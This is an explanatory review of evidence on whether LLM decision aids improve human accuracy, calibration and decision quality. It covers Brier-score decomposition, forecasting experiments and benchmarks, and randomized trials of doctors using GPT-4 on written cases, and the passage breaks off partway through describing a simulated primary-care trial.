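# Do LLM decision aids improve judgement? The evidence on accuracy, calibration and decision quality

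## What it means for a decision aid to improve judgement

A decision aid offers advice, analysis or a recommendation but leaves the final decision to a person. Checklists and risk calculators are old examples. Newer ones use a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary prose. Doctors consult these models about diagnoses, and managers consult them about strategy. Researchers have run many controlled experiments to test whether this help improves decisions. The results depend a good deal on how the researchers define improvement and what they compare.

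Suppose a forecaster has to estimate the probability that a central bank will cut interest rates by June. The forecaster asks a chatbot how often the bank has cut in similar conditions, reads the arguments on both sides, and then writes down a number. A clinic might instead run an LLM in the background to check each note as the clinician enters it and display a warning if the planned treatment looks unsafe. The clinician doesn't ask for this advice and may ignore it. The user can also be another AI. An AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps, may draft a plan and send it to a second model, which lists the plan's faults. The agent then revises the plan or goes ahead with it.

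In each case the user makes the final decision. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain what this means for testing. Developers usually score a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, which measures how often the model is right by itself. The score does not measure what happens when a person uses the model's output, because the person may misread good advice or trust bad advice. Medicine adds a further step, since the physician sees the alert but the outcome that matters is the patient's. A trial that finds no benefit may therefore have tested sound advice that reached the physician in an unhelpful form.

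### Unaided, aided and AI alone

A full evaluation compares three conditions: the unaided person, the aided person and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it augmentation when the aided person does better than the unaided person, and synergy when the aided person does better than both the unaided person and the AI alone.

A decision aid can make people more accurate without making them as accurate as the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from a single study, which kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The aid raised human accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone was still more accurate. When the task was to classify pictures of birds,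 people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. The second result shows synergy, since the combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, even though the AI was less accurate than the people it helped.

The relevant comparison depends on whether the model could make the decision alone. If law, ethics or safety rules that out, the test is augmentation, meaning whether a person does better with the aid than without it. If the model could decide alone, aided people also need to be compared with the model, because if they do worse, involving them adds work and lowers accuracy. Researchers often leave out this second comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effect sizes from experiments with generative AI and found an AI-alone comparison for only 171 of them. On average, aided people did better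 than unaided people but worse than the better of the unaided person and the AI alone.

The choice of unaided condition also affects what a study measures. If the aided group has a chatbot that searches the web and the unaided group has nothing, a gain may come from the extra facts, and a search engine might have produced the same gain. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, address a similar problem in comparisons between teams of AI agents, where one set-up often has more tools or longer transcripts than another. In their experiment, they gave every set-up the same model, tools and prompt template, and varied only how the agents worked together. A comparison with people who have no tools is still informative, but it measures the value of access to the whole tool and is weaker evidence of the value of the advice.

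### Accuracy, calibration and resolution

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of decisions that match the correct answer or the actual outcome. But people's confidence also affects what they do. A doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis may order another test, while one who is 95% sure may start treatment.

Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines it over the long run. If a person gives a set of statements a probability of 80%, they are well calibrated if 80% of the statements turn out true, overconfident if only 70% do, and underconfident if 95% do. A single false statement given a probability of 70% doesn't show poor calibration, because a well-calibrated person would be wrong about three in ten such statements.

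Resolution, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A person who is 75% sure of every answer and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because their confidence doesn't indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong.

The Brier score puts accuracy and confidence into one number. For each question, take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts, and wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they believed. It works. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has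 a 70% chance. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating a bolder 90% gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at twice the modern figure.)

Two people can reach the same Brier score in different ways, and a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows how:

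$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

To compute it, sort the answers into groups by stated probability. Group $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, $P_k$ is the probability stated in that group, $h_k$ is how often the event happened there, and $\bar h$ is how often it happened overall. The terms, as Siegert sets them out in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, are then:

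$$\text{reliability} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(h_k - P_k)^2$$

$$\text{resolution} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(h_k - \bar h)^2$$

$$\text{uncertainty} = \bar h(1-\bar h)$$

The reliability term measures calibration error. Its traditional name is confusing because high "reliability" is bad, and Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest "miscalibration" instead. The term equals how much the score would improve if every stated probability were replaced with how often the event happened when that probability was given. The resolution term grows as the groups differ more in how often the event happened, and it is subtracted from the total.

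The meaning of the uncertainty term changes with the task. For rain forecasts, it depends only on how often it rains, so it is the same for every forecaster who covers the same days. In other tasks, a person chooses an answer and then states the probability that it is right. The "event" is then the person being right, and $\bar h$ is the person's accuracy. For two-option questions, where confidence starts at 50%, Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that one might call this term "knowledge", because it reflects the ability to pick the right answer. Above 50% accuracy, the term shrinks as accuracy rises.

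Suppose a person answers two-option questions. Without an aid, they get 60% right and always state 65% confidence. With an aid, they get 75% right and always state 90% confidence.

| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Stated confidence | 65% | 90% |
| Overconfidence | 5 points | 15 points |
| Calibration term (reliability) | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.15² = 0.0225 |
| Resolution term | 0 | 0 |
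| Uncertainty term | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.2425 | 0.21 |

The Brier score improves from 0.2425 to 0.21. Better answers lower it by 0.0525, and worse calibration raises it by 0.02. Overconfidence triples, and the calibration term rises ninefold. An aid can therefore improve accuracy while worsening calibration, and a study that reports only accuracy or only the Brier score will show the improvement but not the worse calibration.

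This overconfidence harms anyone who acts on their confidence. Suppose the person asks for a second opinion whenever their confidence falls below 80%. They would ask on every question without the aid but never with it, even though one in four of their aided answers is wrong. If the aid had made them completely certain of every answer, their Brier score would have been 0.25, worse than with no aid, despite the same 15-point gain in accuracy.

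Both resolution terms in the table are zero because the person never varies the stated confidence. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, notes that this holds for any forecaster who always gives the same probability. Suppose the aided person is still 75% accurate but states 95% confidence on half the questions and 55% on the other half, and is right exactly that often in each half. Calibration is then perfect, resolution is 0.04, and the Brier score falls to 0.1475. More usefully, the person knows to check the answers given at 55%.

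Brier's own data also show that a forecaster can be well calibrated without ever committing to a firm prediction. In a set of ten daily forecasts, it rained three times. Someone who said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19.

The resolution term ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which forecasts that are always certain and always wrong earn the highest possible resolution because reversing them would give the right answer every time. Small samples also inflate the usual estimates of calibration error and resolution. In a simulation with 250 forecasts at a time, Siegert found that each was about 0.003 too high on average, against true values of 0.034 and 0.029 respectively.

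The choice of questions also affects measured calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about experiments that ask many people only a few questions, because a handful of deceptive ones (such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia) makes good calibration impossible. An experiment with half a dozen medical cases runs the same risk, however many doctors take part.

### Relying on advice too much or too little

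Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Wang and Baiocchi list automation bias and anchoring bias as other names for overreliance, and algorithmic aversion and the medical term alert fatigue for underreliance. A user can shift from one to the other, for instance by losing trust in a tool after seeing it make early mistakes.

Average accuracy hides both underreliance and overreliance. The person who improved from 60 right answers in 100 to 75 might have used an aid that gets 80 right on its own. If the aid's mistakes are unrelated to those the person makes unaided, both would be right on 48 questions and both wrong on 8. Only the aid would be right on 32, and only the person on 12. Using the advice perfectly would give 92 right answers, while always following it would give 80. The person could reach 75 by accepting the aid's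 answer on 25 of the 32 questions where it helps and 10 of the 12 where it does harm. They would then make seven errors of underreliance and ten of overreliance, despite the 15-point gain.

The balance between accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice matters because reducing one error tends to increase the other. A warning that makes users more sceptical will stop some of them from accepting wrong advice, but it will probably also lead more of them to reject correct advice. To measure both errors, researchers have to record what people thought before they saw the advice, or deliberately give them wrong advice and count how many follow it.

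Users need to be able to tell good advice from bad, case by case. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is likely to be correct and rejecting it otherwise, and they show mathematically that an aid's resolution can matter more to the user than its accuracy. For example, a person who is right 70% of the time, and knows it, consults an aid that is right 75% of the time and always shows the same confidence. The person does best by always following it, and is then right 75% of the time. A second aid is right only 70% of the time overall, but it shows 95% confidence on half the questions and 45% on the other half, and is right that often in each. If the person does equally well on both halves, following this aid on the first half and ignoring it on the second makes them right 82.5% of the time, so the less accurate aid is more useful.

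Li and Steyvers also ran an online experiment in which people judged which colour of dot was most numerous in a noisy animation. Participants saw the AI's confidence as a number beside each recommendation, and their decisions improved when that number tracked correctness more closely. People reading a chatbot's fluent argument often have no such number and have to guess its confidence from the tone.

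Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That would explain why the bird-watchers improved with help from a less accurate AI, while the people judging hotel reviews did worse with a more accurate AI than it did alone. This is a hypothesis, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

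The discussion so far assumes that each decision has a known correct answer, but many have none, or have one that becomes known only years later. Researchers then often fall back on process ratings, in which experts judge how well someone made or documented a decision rather than its outcome. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the difference with a company that might judge a hiring decision by whether the new employee performs well, or by whether the managers chose thoughtfully and fairly.

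A good decision can turn out badly because of chance. *Would You Know a Good Decision if You Saw One?* gives the example of an exploration well, which can be a very good decision to drill and still turn out dry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of finding oil worth $60 million. It earns $8 million on average, so a company that can bear the risk should drill, even though the well will find nothing seven times out of ten.

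One outcome is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the decision behind it. A careless team might drill where the chance of oil is only 10%, which loses $4 million on average. Its wells would be dry 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the careful team. If an observer thinks each team is equally likely to have drilled a particular well, learning that it was dry should raise their probability that it was the careless team from 50% to about 56%. Experiments on decision aids need many answers for the same reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 75%, by the usual statistical standard, researchers need roughly 150 independent answers in each condition. A single case in which a chatbot saved or ruined a decision provides almost no evidence about how it will affect the next one.

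Knowing how a decision turned out affects how people judge it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave participants descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including the outcomes, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking. Participants knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known, so the outcome should have made no difference, but they rated decisions more favourably when things had gone well. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 under a preregistered plan and found the same effect. Experts who rate the decision process should therefore do so before they learn the outcome.

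Process ratings have another weakness that is particular to language models. LLMs are very good at producing orderly, well-argued text, so an expert may rate a written plan higher because the aid improved the write-up, even if the choice itself is unchanged. Hiding from the raters which plans had an LLM's help is a sensible precaution, but it does not remove the problem, because the raters still read the improved text.

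## Forecasting world events with a chatbot's help

Forecasting avoids the problem with process ratings because forecasts can be scored against what happened. If a forecaster predicts in November that fewer migrants will cross the Mediterranean in December, the question "resolves" when the count is published in January. Anyone can then score the forecast, regardless of how well it was argued. Because the December count does not exist in November, the model also cannot have seen the answer in its training data, which is a worry with most tests of LLMs.

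A good decision takes more than a good forecast. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a case in which AI support made forecasts more accurate and reduced product waste, but also lowered total sales.

### An experiment with 991 forecasters

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, put six questions to online participants in November 2023. Each asked for a number that nobody would know until the end of December: the closing value of a US transport share index, migrant arrivals by sea in the Mediterranean, the computing power of the bitcoin network (its "hash rate"), commercial flights in operation, new AI papers on a preprint server, and the dollar's price in roubles. Participants earned $5 and had a chance at a $100 prize for accuracy. The analysis covers the 991 who passed an attention check and used the chatbot they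 had received, which chance decided:

- The *superforecasting assistant* was GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time. Its prompt told it to reason like a superforecaster, the name for people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It was to start from how often similar things had happened, break the problem into parts and give a range.
- The *overconfident assistant* was the same model with a prompt that told it to neglect those base rates and to be too sure of itself.
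- The *control chatbot* was an older and much weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions to be helpful but never to forecast.

The researchers measured how far each estimate fell from the true value, trimmed the extremes, and divided by the spread in the control group so that they could average errors across questions with different units, such as flights and roubles. Lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

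| | Control chatbot | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average error without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error of the group's median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Error of the group's median without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

In the preregistered analysis, the superforecasting assistant cut error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%. The difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

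One question had a large effect on that result. Many participants seem to have confused bitcoin's hash rate with its price in dollars and entered numbers that were far too small. People with the overconfident assistant made this mistake less often. Their median estimate was about 100,000 times higher than that of people with the superforecasting assistant, and much closer to the truth. Schoenegger and colleagues could not explain why the two groups differed. When the question was excluded, the superforecasting assistant cut error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, and the difference between them became statistically significant.

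Dropping the bitcoin question is reasonable, but the researchers decided to do it after seeing the data. Both assistants beat the control chatbot with or without it, so that finding is fairly secure. The ranking of the two assistants is less secure because it depends on one question. The experiment had many participants but only six questions, and a different six might have produced a different ranking.

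### Why bad advice helped

Even the 29% gain among people who used the overconfident assistant is hard to explain, because the assistant's own forecasts were so inaccurate. When the researchers asked each assistant directly for forecasts, the overconfident one was worse than the superforecasting one on every question. It put Mediterranean arrivals at nearly six times the true figure and AI papers at more than four times. The superforecasting assistant was 20% too high on the arrivals and 55% too low on the papers.

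Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself accounted for much of the improvement, because talking through numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people deliberate. Alternatively, even a poor estimate from the model may have helped by correcting wild guesses, since an estimate four times too high is still far better than one a thousand times too high. Few people know how many commercial flights operate on a given day, and some answers were so far off that, before trimming, the groups' average errors differed by up to a thousandfold on some questions.

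The group medians fit this second explanation. Wild guesses have little effect on a median, so an aid that mainly prevents them should do little to improve it. Excluding bitcoin, the median error in the overconfident assistant's group was nearly double the control group's, 0.28 against 0.15, even though its members were more accurate on average. The assistant may have helped people who would have guessed wildly while biasing everyone else's forecasts in the same direction. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites earlier work in which AI advice also made individuals more accurate and the crowd less so. With bitcoin included, however, the overconfident assistant's group had the best median of the three, and Schoenegger and colleagues draw no conclusion about crowds. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that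 the experiment does not isolate the cause of the gain.

Opening a chat window and typing a question might make people take the task more seriously, but all three groups did that, so it can't explain the differences between them. However, the control chatbot was a weaker model than the assistants and also refused to forecast. Testing a GPT-4-Turbo that discussed the questions without giving numbers would have separated the effects of these two differences.

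Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so it does not strictly measure how much a chatbot improves on unaided forecasting. The control group's weak chatbot could have distracted or misled them, which would make the other assistants look more helpful than they were. Schoenegger and colleagues think it unlikely that the assistants were worse than no help, but say they cannot tell from their data. A comparison with a search engine would also have been useful, because GPT-4-Turbo had no internet access and its training data ended in April 2023. Anyone who looked up the latest value of the share index would have had more recent information than the assistant.

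The study also had no AI-alone condition scored on the same scale, so it could not test for synergy. Nor could it measure calibration, because the six questions asked for single numbers rather than probabilities. An assistant built to be overconfident might well have made its users overconfident, but the study could not have detected this.

The researchers expected weaker forecasters to gain more, as weaker consultants and call-centre staff had in earlier studies, but they saw no such difference. This is weak evidence that everyone benefits equally, because they sorted people by skill using three short warm-up questions, and the "skilled" half did not do significantly better on the main questions.

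### AI forecasters catch up with the professionals

These findings concern a model from 2023, when AI was the weaker partner. Schoenegger and colleagues note that GPT-4 had recently done worse than the median of a human crowd in a live tournament, and had not clearly beaten a strategy that uses no information. They also warn that keeping a person involved might not always be valuable. In chess, they say, people could make the difference in human-computer teams for about ten years from 1994, but after that the machines were much stronger.

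Forecasting may be going the same way. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports results from the institute's own benchmark. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Half of the benchmark is "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as share prices. A model's ability to process data is a large advantage on these. The other half is "market questions" from prediction platforms, many of them about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions too.

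A high p-value means the data don't show a clear difference between the two, which is weaker than showing they are equal. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the result, but its central objection is fair. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which Good Judgment says do better than individuals, and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The AI systems' scores have kept improving, but they are still compared with the scores from that 2024 round, which used different questions. The institute lists the age of the human data among its caveats, and planned a new superforecaster round for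 autumn 2026.

The people tested in 2024 and the machines tested in 2026 answered different questions, so on market questions ForecastBench compares each forecaster with the market. It takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the score that the market price would have earned. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the public data, reports that the 39 superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on the 57 of their questions that had resolved, while Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on its own questions. "Parity" on these questions means that the two margins are similar. The comparison assumes that beating the market was about as hard in 2026 as in 2024.

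Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy the market price. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus notes that the superforecasters also saw the prices, and that some of them wrote about using them. Of 527 AI entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models, which were given the price, scored 68.1 on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. For a question that already has a busy prediction market, looking up the price may therefore help more than asking a typical chatbot.

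FutureEval, a tournament series run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids both of Good Judgment's main complaints because it uses new human forecasts each season and hides them from the bots. Ten professionals and the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the organisers combine each side's answers into a team forecast. A negative score means that the professionals did better, and zero means a tie. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the bots' scores as −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two of 2025, and −1.25 in spring 2026. The latest score, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is −0.26 points per question, a lead for the professionals that is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935).

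Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. But Metaculus selected these people for their skill, and someone who asks a chatbot about an election or an interest rate is very unlikely to be one of them. The AI alone is now probably a better forecaster than that person.

### What a person can still add

Being less accurate than the AI does not make a person useless to it. What matters is whether the person's disagreements with the AI point towards the truth. Let $a$ be the AI's probability, $p$ the person's, and $y$ the outcome (1 or 0). A combined forecast moves some fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the AI to the person:

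$$\text{combined} = a + \lambda(p-a)$$

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out the best fraction and the resulting improvement in the Brier score. They do it for a model that adds to a market's forecast, but the algebra is the same for a person who adds to a model's:

$$\lambda^* = -\frac{E[(p-a)(a-y)]}{E[(p-a)^2]} \qquad\qquad \text{improvement} = \frac{\big(E[(p-a)(a-y)]\big)^2}{E[(p-a)^2]}$$

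The term $(a-y)$ is the AI's error. If the person tends to forecast lower than the AI when the AI is too high, and higher when it is too low, $\lambda^*$ is positive and the person's forecast deserves some weight.

Suppose an AI gives 70% to each of a set of events, and 70% of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). A person says 90% for half of the events and 50% for the rest, and these happen 75% and 65% of the time. The person can tell which events are more likely but exaggerates the difference, and scores 0.23, worse than the AI. Moving the AI's forecasts a quarter of the way towards the person's gives 75% and 65%, which score 0.2075, better than either. Moving them halfway gives 0.21, no better than the AI alone, and overruling the AI entirely gives 0.23. The benefit depends on choosing the right weight, and someone reading a chatbot's forecast has to choose it by intuition.

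Tiwari and colleagues took 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, and added forecasts from four open-weight models. A computer program learned from past results how much weight to give each forecast. The best of the four models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, but the combination was still 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). Most of the gain came from questions where few people had taken part. The program gave the models a net weight of about 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, and about 0.03 in the quarter with the most.

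A model could add only about half as much to an existing forecast if it saw that forecast before making its own. If the same holds for people, they would do better to write down a probability before looking at the AI's, but Tiwari and colleagues did not test people. Their models were fairly small, had no web search, and made their forecasts after the events had happened (with precautions against leaked answers). On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar, but the interval included zero.

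The gains shrink when people and AI make the same mistakes. For two unbiased forecasters who are equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated, averaging halves the mean squared error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it falls by only 5%. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, add a further difficulty, which is that people seldom know how good an AI is at the kind of question in front of them. They ask when a person can be certain of gaining from its forecast anyway. In the simplest version of their model, the condition is:

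$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{noise in the person's forecasts}}{\text{total variation in the person's forecasts}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the lowest covariance that the AI's forecasts might have with the truth, and $\gamma$ is the highest covariance that the person's and the AI's errors might have with each other. If the person and the AI tend to err in opposite directions, $\gamma$ is negative and any real signal from the AI is enough for the person to gain safely. If they tend to err in the same direction, the AI's forecasts have to be good and the person's have to be noisy. Experts have the least room to gain safely because their forecasts contain little noise.

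Byun and Wilder then found that GPT-5's errors correlated with those of human forecasters, at 0.22 for predictions about 43 social science experiments and 0.96 for ForecastBench questions. The ForecastBench figure looks suspect, because the human forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice that of answering 50% every time. The social science figure is more believable and leaves more room for people to contribute. Prompts that told the model to be contrarian or to correct for human mistakes rarely helped. Only one turned a correlation negative, for the social science predictions, and the improvement was small.

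Groups may benefit more than individuals do from differences among people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises work by Abels and Lenaerts, who formed groups of 2 to 16 from people, LLMs or both. The mixed groups did best. The LLMs were more accurate than the people but tended to be less varied.

Good Judgment has long argued for combining superforecasters with AI, and repeats the case in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Its best example of what people contribute is the US central bank's decision to cut interest rates in September 2025. Superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system that relied on market prices was for a time below 90%. On one question, though, forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by 0.0064, and a forecaster who is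 habitually certain will eventually be wrong and take a much larger penalty. Neither of Good Judgment's articles reports a controlled comparison of superforecasters using AI with the AI alone.

In a small pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared unaided people, aided people and AI alone. The participants were 78 adults in Berkeley, California, in teams of three. Twelve teams worked unaided and fourteen had one of four LLMs, which ranged from small open models to Gemini 3 Pro. Each person forecast ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On a Brier scale multiplied by 100, where lower is better, unaided people averaged 14.7, the models alone 5.5 and the market 3.5. Combining Ming's subgroups gives the aided people an average of about 13.6, barely better than unaided people and far worse than the models they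 consulted.

Ming draws attention to differences within the aided group. After the fact, she sorted its members by how they had worked:

| How they used the model | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted its answer with little added reasoning ("Automators") | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used it to check a guess they had already made ("Validators") | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it ("Cyborgs") | 9 | 3.8 |

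The "Cyborgs" scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and perspective-taking. These results are too weak to support advice on how to use a chatbot, because two of the groups had nine people each and teammates' forecasts were probably not independent. Nobody assigned the styles either, so the people who reasoned back and forth with the chatbot may have differed in other ways that made them accurate. Ming writes that the Cyborgs matched or beat the market, although their average was slightly worse than the market's. Ming presents the pilot as a source of hypotheses and is preparing a larger, preregistered trial that would, where feasible, assign people to a way of working with the model.

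## Doctors and members of the public working through written medical cases

In the Berkeley forecasting pilot, aided people did far worse than the models they consulted. Medical researchers had already run into the same problem with doctors. Most of their trials use vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Experts agree on the right answers beforehand, so researchers can score many people on the same cases without putting a patient at risk. (Trials in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics have since tested decision aids with real patients.)

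### Fifty doctors with and without GPT-4

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 US doctors in late 2023, about half of them still in specialist training. They randomly chose 25 to have access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT. All 50 could use their normal sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

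For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%.

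Although the trial didn't find a benefit, it was large enough to exclude, at the 95% level, an average gain of more than 8 points. GPT-4 alone scored an adjusted 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, so doctors who copied its answers would have gained about twice that limit. The confidence interval still includes a small loss, as well as a gain of 5 or 6 points, which could be worth having.

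The 92% score is uncertain because it comes from three runs on six cases, and the interval for the 16-point lead runs from 2 to 30. The marking scheme also rewarded thorough writing, with up to 12 points for the findings for and against the three candidate diagnoses and at most 2 for the final diagnosis. This may have favoured GPT-4, which tends to write out all the reasons, over a hurried doctor who named the right disease but wrote down half of them. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right (interval 0.9 to 4.0), which suggests a benefit but is also consistent with none.

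Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors got so little from a model that did so well alone because they prompted it poorly, since a model's answers depend heavily on how people phrase the request. The doctors might also have anchored on their first impression, or read the right diagnosis on the screen and dismissed it. The trial tested none of these explanations. Nobody in the GPT-4 group had training in prompting, so there was no trained group for comparison. The doctors also didn't record a diagnosis before they opened the chatbot, so their scores don't show which doctors prompted badly and which ignored good advice. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), a review, adds that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause either.

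Three transcripts were lost, but the other 22 show that every doctor used the chatbot, so lack of use does not explain the result. Doctors who already used such tools at least monthly gained 5 points and the rest gained nothing, but the interval for the regular users runs from −7 to 16.

### A gain on treatment decisions

Much of the same team then ran a second trial, on what to do for the patient. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors five cases with questions about tests, treatment and the patient's circumstances. Information arrived in stages, and the doctors could not go back and change earlier answers. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The aid therefore produced augmentation,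 and the aided doctors roughly matched the model without beating it. (The low percentages don't mean poor care. The marking schemes listed every reasonable point that an expert panel could think of, and nobody makes them all.)

Because the schemes gave credit for good points without deducting any for bad ones, longer answers had an advantage. The trial's preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), warned that the aided doctors might have scored better only because they wrote more. When the researchers adjusted for length in the published version, the gain fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth, because the extra length may be padding or may cover something the doctor would otherwise have forgotten, and the adjustment removes some of both.

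The researchers also rated the answers for potential harm, which partly makes up for the missing penalties. They found little difference, with severe harm possible in 7.7% of the aided answers and 7.5% of the others.

The two trials do not show that GPT-4 helps with treatment but not with diagnosis. The second trial included some diagnostic questions, and on those the aided doctors gained 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0), more than on the management questions. The intervals for the two main results also overlap a good deal, and the 4.5-point gap between them could easily be chance in trials of this size, even ignoring the different scales.

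### When the model's suggestion is wrong

Neither trial shows what doctors did when GPT-4 was wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave some AI-trained doctors error-free recommendations and others recommendations that included errors, a design that researchers also use outside medicine. The doctors could choose whether to consult the model, which the trial's registry entry, *Trust or Verify?*, names as ChatGPT-4o.

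*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which wrong AI advice misled physicians despite their training in AI. This is evidence that general training in AI does not remove overreliance, but the experiment does not measure the size of the effect in practice. Both groups had AI advice, so the comparison measures how much worse wrong advice is than right advice. Whether physicians would be better off without AI depends on how often the model errs in ordinary use, and in an experiment like this the researchers set the error rate.

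Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) let the errors occur naturally in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, a commercial tool built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform, without the doctors having to write a prompt. At the end of each consultation, the doctors could submit up to three diagnoses.

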